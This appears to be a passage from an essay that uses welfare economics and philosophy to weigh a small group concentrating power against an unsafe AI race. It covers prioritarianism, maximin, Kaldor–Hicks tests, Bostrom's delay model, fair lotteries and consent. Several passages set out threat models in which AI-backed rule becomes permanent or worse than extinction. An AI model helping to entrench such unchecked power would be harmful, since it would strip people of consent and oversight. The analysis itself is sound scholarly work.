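
The ex post result is also fragile. Prioritarians normally consider welfare over a whole life, and people who die in a catastrophe have already lived part of theirs. If we add 100 to every number to represent the years people have already lived, total welfare ranks the plans as before, but the ex post rule now favours racing, by 13.21 to 13.10. Anyone who defends concentration by appeal to the worst off therefore has to say how badly off someone who dies at forty is.

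Maximin goes further and makes the worst-off person as well off as possible, however little anyone else gains. Applied to final outcomes, it gives a tie, since either plan could leave everyone at 0. If we break the tie by choosing the plan less likely to do that, concentrating wins. Applied to people's prospects, maximin favours racing, because outsiders have the worst prospects under both plans, and theirs are better under racing (77) than under concentrating (72).

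Maximin also has the long-standing problem that it puts the worst off first, however little they gain. If a pill could either stop one very ill man's headaches from getting slightly worse or cure thousands of slightly healthier people of a serious disease, under maximin the man would get it. Few people would accept that, which is a good reason to prefer a rule that gives the worse off strong but limited priority.

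### Could the winners pay the losers?

A change is a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. In the basic example, concentrating power isn't a Pareto improvement on racing, because it lowers outsiders' prospects from 77 to 72. Racing isn't a Pareto improvement on concentrating power either, because insiders would lose 10.

If the few always kept their promise, everyone's prospects would improve, from 80 to 90 for insiders and from 79 to 84 for outsiders. Even then, some people could end up worse off than if the race had continued. The chance of shared power is 15 points lower under concentration, so there is at least a 15% chance that the plan prevents power from being shared when it otherwise would have been.

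Since almost every policy hurts somebody, economists wanted a test that a policy could pass even if it left some people worse off. Nicholas Kaldor proposed in 1939 that a change is an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. In John Hicks's version, a change is an improvement if the losers could not pay the winners enough to give it up, and neither test requires anybody to actually pay.

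Suppose there are 10 rich insiders and 90 outsiders. Each insider would pay $1 million to gain a point of expected welfare, while each outsider would accept $10,000 to lose one. If concentrating power gives each insider 10 points and takes 5 from each outsider, the insiders would pay up to $100 million in total, and the outsiders would accept a total of $4.5 million. Concentrating power therefore passes both tests easily, although average welfare falls.

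The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this bias towards the rich as typical of such tests, and adds that they can produce contradictory rankings, with A above B and B above A. If the winners do compensate the losers, the change is a Pareto improvement and a weaker test is unnecessary. If they don't, the fact that they could have does little for the losers. With AI, the winners are more likely not to pay, because they might be too powerful for anyone to make them pay.

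The criteria disagree less as the few become more trustworthy. This table shows which plan wins when outsiders get 40, when the few keep their promise of 80 on 45% of occasions, and when they always keep it:

| Criterion | Outsiders get 40 | Promise kept 45% of the time | Promise always kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total or average | Racing | Concentrating | Concentrating |
| Priority, ex post | Concentrating | Concentrating | Concentrating |
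| Priority, ex ante | Racing | Concentrating | Concentrating |
| Priority, equal equivalent | Racing | Concentrating | Concentrating |
| Maximin on prospects | Racing | Racing | Concentrating |
| Pareto on prospects | Neither | Neither | Concentrating |
| Kaldor–Hicks, rich insiders | Concentrating | Concentrating | Concentrating |

But racing and concentrating power are seldom the only choices. Suppose a joint slowdown would give a 13% chance of catastrophe, 80% of shared power and 7% of rule by a few. If outsiders score 40 under rule by a few, the slowdown scores 83.2 on average and improves everyone's prospects compared with racing. Even if the few always keep their promise, the slowdown scores higher on average than concentrating power, by 85.7 to 84.6. Insiders would still prefer to concentrate power, which gives them 90 rather than 87. If such a slowdown is feasible, concentrating power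 fails the necessity condition on these numbers.

### People who do not exist yet

The example so far includes only people alive today. If a catastrophe killed everyone, it would also prevent every later generation from existing. All those missing lives are a loss in total welfare, but not in average welfare or on a person-affecting view, where only the interests of people who already exist matter.

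Suppose that without a catastrophe, 99 people will live in the future for every person alive now. These extra people raise the stakes of shared power as much as the stakes of survival, so safety doesn't automatically outweigh everything else. If each outcome is as good for them as it is for us, concentrating power still scores better only if v is more than 60.

The result then depends mainly on how long the few stay in power. If their rule ends within our lifetimes and later generations get 100, the average value across all generations is 99.5, and concentrating power is far better than racing. If their rule never ends and outsiders always get 40, the average is 46, and racing is better. In this example, concentrating power is better unless the chance of permanent rule is above about 74%.

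That would be a comfortable margin for any past dictatorship, since they all ended. 80,000 Hours warns that rule through AI might not end. AI systems could replace the people a ruler depends on and keep enforcing the ruler's wishes after the ruler dies.

Permanent rule could also preserve the rulers' moral mistakes. 80,000 Hours asks readers to imagine the blind spots of the Romans or the Victorians becoming permanent policy. Most Romans saw nothing wrong with slavery, and a well-meaning Roman who set up a permanent world order would probably have kept it. Rulers who wanted to find out what was right might reflect more than people in a divided world would, but they would draw on a narrow range of experience.

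The quality of life under a small ruling group is just as uncertain. The rulers might be decent people who took power reluctantly to stop an unsafe AI race, though 80,000 Hours, which mentions this possibility, doesn't find it very convincing. However, the Khmer Rouge, a small group with unchecked power, murdered a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979.

### Futures worse than extinction

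Catastrophe may not be the worst outcome. A cruel ruler with advanced AI could keep people alive in misery, and such a life may be worse than no life at all.

Suppose rule by a few is usually worth 70 but has a small chance, s, of being worth −300. Its expected value is then 70(1 − s) − 300s, which drops below the 60 needed for concentrating power to be the better option once s is above 2.7%, or about 1 in 37. The LessWrong author who thinks that "secure power purifies" put the chance of a truly horrible outcome at 1–10%, so even a defender's estimate includes probabilities high enough to make concentrating power the worse option on these numbers.

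The −300 is a guess, and a race could produce such futures too, for example if a cruel government won it. The calculation still shows that a defender of concentration needs to argue more than that the few would probably rule well, because a small chance of something dreadful can outweigh a large chance of something fairly good.

### What delay costs people now alive

Many plans to concentrate power are meant to give safety research more time, and people die during the delay. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) works out what this implies for people alive today and leaves future generations for later work.

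Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to a dangerous operation that a patient with severe heart disease is considering, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day. A successful superintelligence might cure ageing, and people who kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old would live for about another 1,400 years on average. Bostrom puts the present average at 40 more years. If launching superintelligence immediately has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, so x must be below about 97%.

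The result depends heavily on those 1,400 years. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, at the same quality of life, the threshold would fall to 33%. In the model, a 3% chance of 1,400 years also counts as slightly better than a certain 40 years, and few people would take that bet. Bostrom's later models allow for such caution.

They also allow for waiting. In the simplest of them, people die at a yearly rate m₀ before superintelligence and m₁ after it, while the risk of catastrophe starts at p₀ and falls at a rate r as safety research advances. The best time to wait is

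t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

or no time at all if this is negative. With Bostrom's death rates of 1/40 and 1/1,400, and a risk that falls by a tenth each year, the formula gives no wait for an initial risk of 10%, about eight months for 20% and about nine years for 50%.

The model probably overstates how many people would die during short delays. Its death rate of 1/40 means 2.5% of people die each year, but the actual 170,000 deaths a day come to about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the world's population. The constant rate gives the right average lifespan but puts too many of the deaths in the first few years. Longer waits would score better with a more realistic rate.

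In the invented example, racing leaves 80% of people alive, while concentrating power leaves alive 90% of those who live to see superintelligence. The two approaches would leave the same number alive if 11% of people died during the delay. That would take about 14 years at today's death rate, or somewhat less as the present population aged, and less than five years at the model's rate. A plan to concentrate power could therefore still save lives among people now alive if it delayed superintelligence by a few years, but probably not if it did so by decades, unless medicine improved greatly in the meantime.

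Giving priority to the worse off usually strengthens the case for speed, since people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. Bostrom considers the opposite view, that nobody gains much from living past about seventy, which would favour the young and support longer delays. He thinks that view comes mostly from the frailty and loneliness of old age today, which superintelligence might cure.

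People who count future generations can reasonably wait far longer to launch AI than people who care only about their own survival. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the danger of launching AI against the danger that something else destroys humanity first. Waiting another year is worthwhile if the proportional increase in the chance of a safe launch exceeds that year's chance of extinction from other causes. That chance of extinction is probably much smaller than any one person's chance of dying. Binder therefore concludes that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than humanity should, which is a reason to be wary of letting a few executives choose the launch date.

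A single actor in control could also wait too long. Bostrom warns that if the people in charge are never very old or very ill, they may always prefer another postponement. Competition normally limits such delay, but a dominant actor has no competitors. Bostrom prefers that developers move quickly to the point where they could build AGI, then pause briefly before using it widely. During that pause, researchers can study the real system. He summarizes this approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." The leading developer could follow it by giving up some of its lead to work on safety, without shutting down other laboratories.

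*Optimal timing for superintelligence* has angered some people who fear AI. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom, who at 58 worries that AI will kill him before he turns 65, calls accelerating AI in present circumstances abhorrent. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of the paper complains that its calculation assumes away nearly all the moral and practical problems, and that people will quote it in favour of acceleration anyway. Bostrom appears to have replied that he would not endorse the person-affecting stance all things considered, and that he wanted to examine one part of a complicated question at a time. Read that way, the paper is useful because it shows that delay has victims, though it does not show that they outweigh everyone who might live later.

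### Fair chances

Expected welfare also ignores how people's chances are distributed, as the economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967. *Fairness and risk attitudes* (Bradley and Stefánsson, 2023) illustrates the point with one kidney and two patients who need it equally. Giving the kidney to the first patient produces the same expected welfare as tossing a coin for it. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives the second patient a "fair shake".

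The same is true of places among the insiders. If the few filled these places by a worldwide lottery instead of reserving them for their friends, average welfare would still be 73.8, but everyone would have that prospect, instead of 90 for some people and 72 for the rest. In the version where the few keep their promise 45% of the time, the lottery would turn a plan that makes 90% of people worse off into one that improves everyone's prospects by about half a point. Nobody proposes such a lottery, and the likely insiders already have a good idea that they would be included.

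In one of several replies to Diamond, Broome describes the outcomes more fully, so that losing a fair draw and being passed over count as different results. The coin toss can then have higher expected welfare. Bradley and Stefánsson see some truth in this, but point out that it leaves open how to redescribe outcomes and whether we can always do so without contradiction.

A second reply is to judge people's prospects first, as ex ante priority does. The insider lottery then scores slightly higher, at 8.591 to 8.585. But ex ante priority can also rank the coin toss above a direct gift of the kidney, even though the result is no better than the gift whichever way the coin lands.

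Bradley and Stefánsson prefer to treat chances as goods in their own right. A 50% chance of a kidney may be worth more to a patient than half the value of a kidney, so giving two patients a 50% chance each can do more good than guaranteeing the kidney to one. This fits how people feel about being considered, but it is less clear how much having had a chance in a lottery would comfort someone who lost it and now lives under a dictator.

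Broome also raised a harder puzzle about two coin tosses. One gives the good to one of two people, and the other gives it to both or neither. Each person has the same chance in both tosses, but the second may seem even fairer because its outcome is always equal. Harsanyi's argument requires the two tosses to be equally good, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is hard to find a criterion that ranks all these options in the intuitive order.

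For AI, "both or neither" resembles a gamble between shared power and extinction, while "one or the other" resembles the certainty that half of humanity will rule the rest. Someone who cared enough about equality might choose the gamble because people would be equal under either outcome, but the equality of extinction is a terrible reason to risk it. The philosopher Derek Parfit made a similar complaint, now called the Levelling Down Objection, against the view that inequality is bad in itself. That view implies that a disaster that ruins the better off and helps nobody is in one way an improvement.

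### Good results and fair treatment

A plan can pass every test in the table and still be unfair. Suppose the few always keep their promise, so that everyone's prospects improve. A treaty conference might approve the plan after hearing from the rivals, or the leader might carry it out by breaking into its rivals' computers. If each person's welfare is the same either way, the two are equally good by any criterion based only on welfare.

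Impartiality itself causes part of the problem. Under the usual principle of anonymity, swapping the insiders and the outsiders makes an outcome neither better nor worse. This rightly prevents the leader from giving its own people's welfare more weight. But under the same principle, it doesn't matter whether the insiders earned their places, drew them by lot or took them by force.

One could follow Broome and count unfair treatment as lowering people's welfare. This works for a rival who is humiliated or frightened. It works less well for a villager who never learns that the leader rigged the vote, because the leader has cheated her even though she may feel no worse.

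A fair procedure can also lead to a worse result. If the few would keep their promise 45% of the time, concentrating power raises average welfare slightly, but 90 people out of 100 have reason to vote against it, so a fair vote would block it. That loss is small, and the voters have a good reason to accept it. The loss could be larger if a dangerous laboratory has a right to a hearing before anyone can close it. If the hearing takes six months and adds one percentage point to the risk of killing everyone, the expected loss is 80 million lives. Closing the laboratory by emergency order and holding the hearing afterwards would avoid most of that loss and keep much of the fairness.

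Critch, who once considered writing about this conflict, described a boundary between "unilaterally maximizing (altruistic) utility" and preserving the norms of consent and coordination that let many parties live together. If we plot each plan by expected welfare and consent, the boundary consists of the plans that nobody can improve on one measure without making them worse on the other.

Only plans on the boundary involve a real trade-off between welfare and consent. If most governments would agree to the slowdown in the example, it scores higher than concentrating power on both welfare (83.2 to 73.8) and consent (by a wide margin), so nobody has to weigh one against the other. The choice is hard if no government will sign, the race is very dangerous and the few who hold power would probably rule well. Concentrating power might then offer more welfare than any plan people would agree to,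 and welfare criteria alone cannot determine how much extra welfare would justify acting without their consent.
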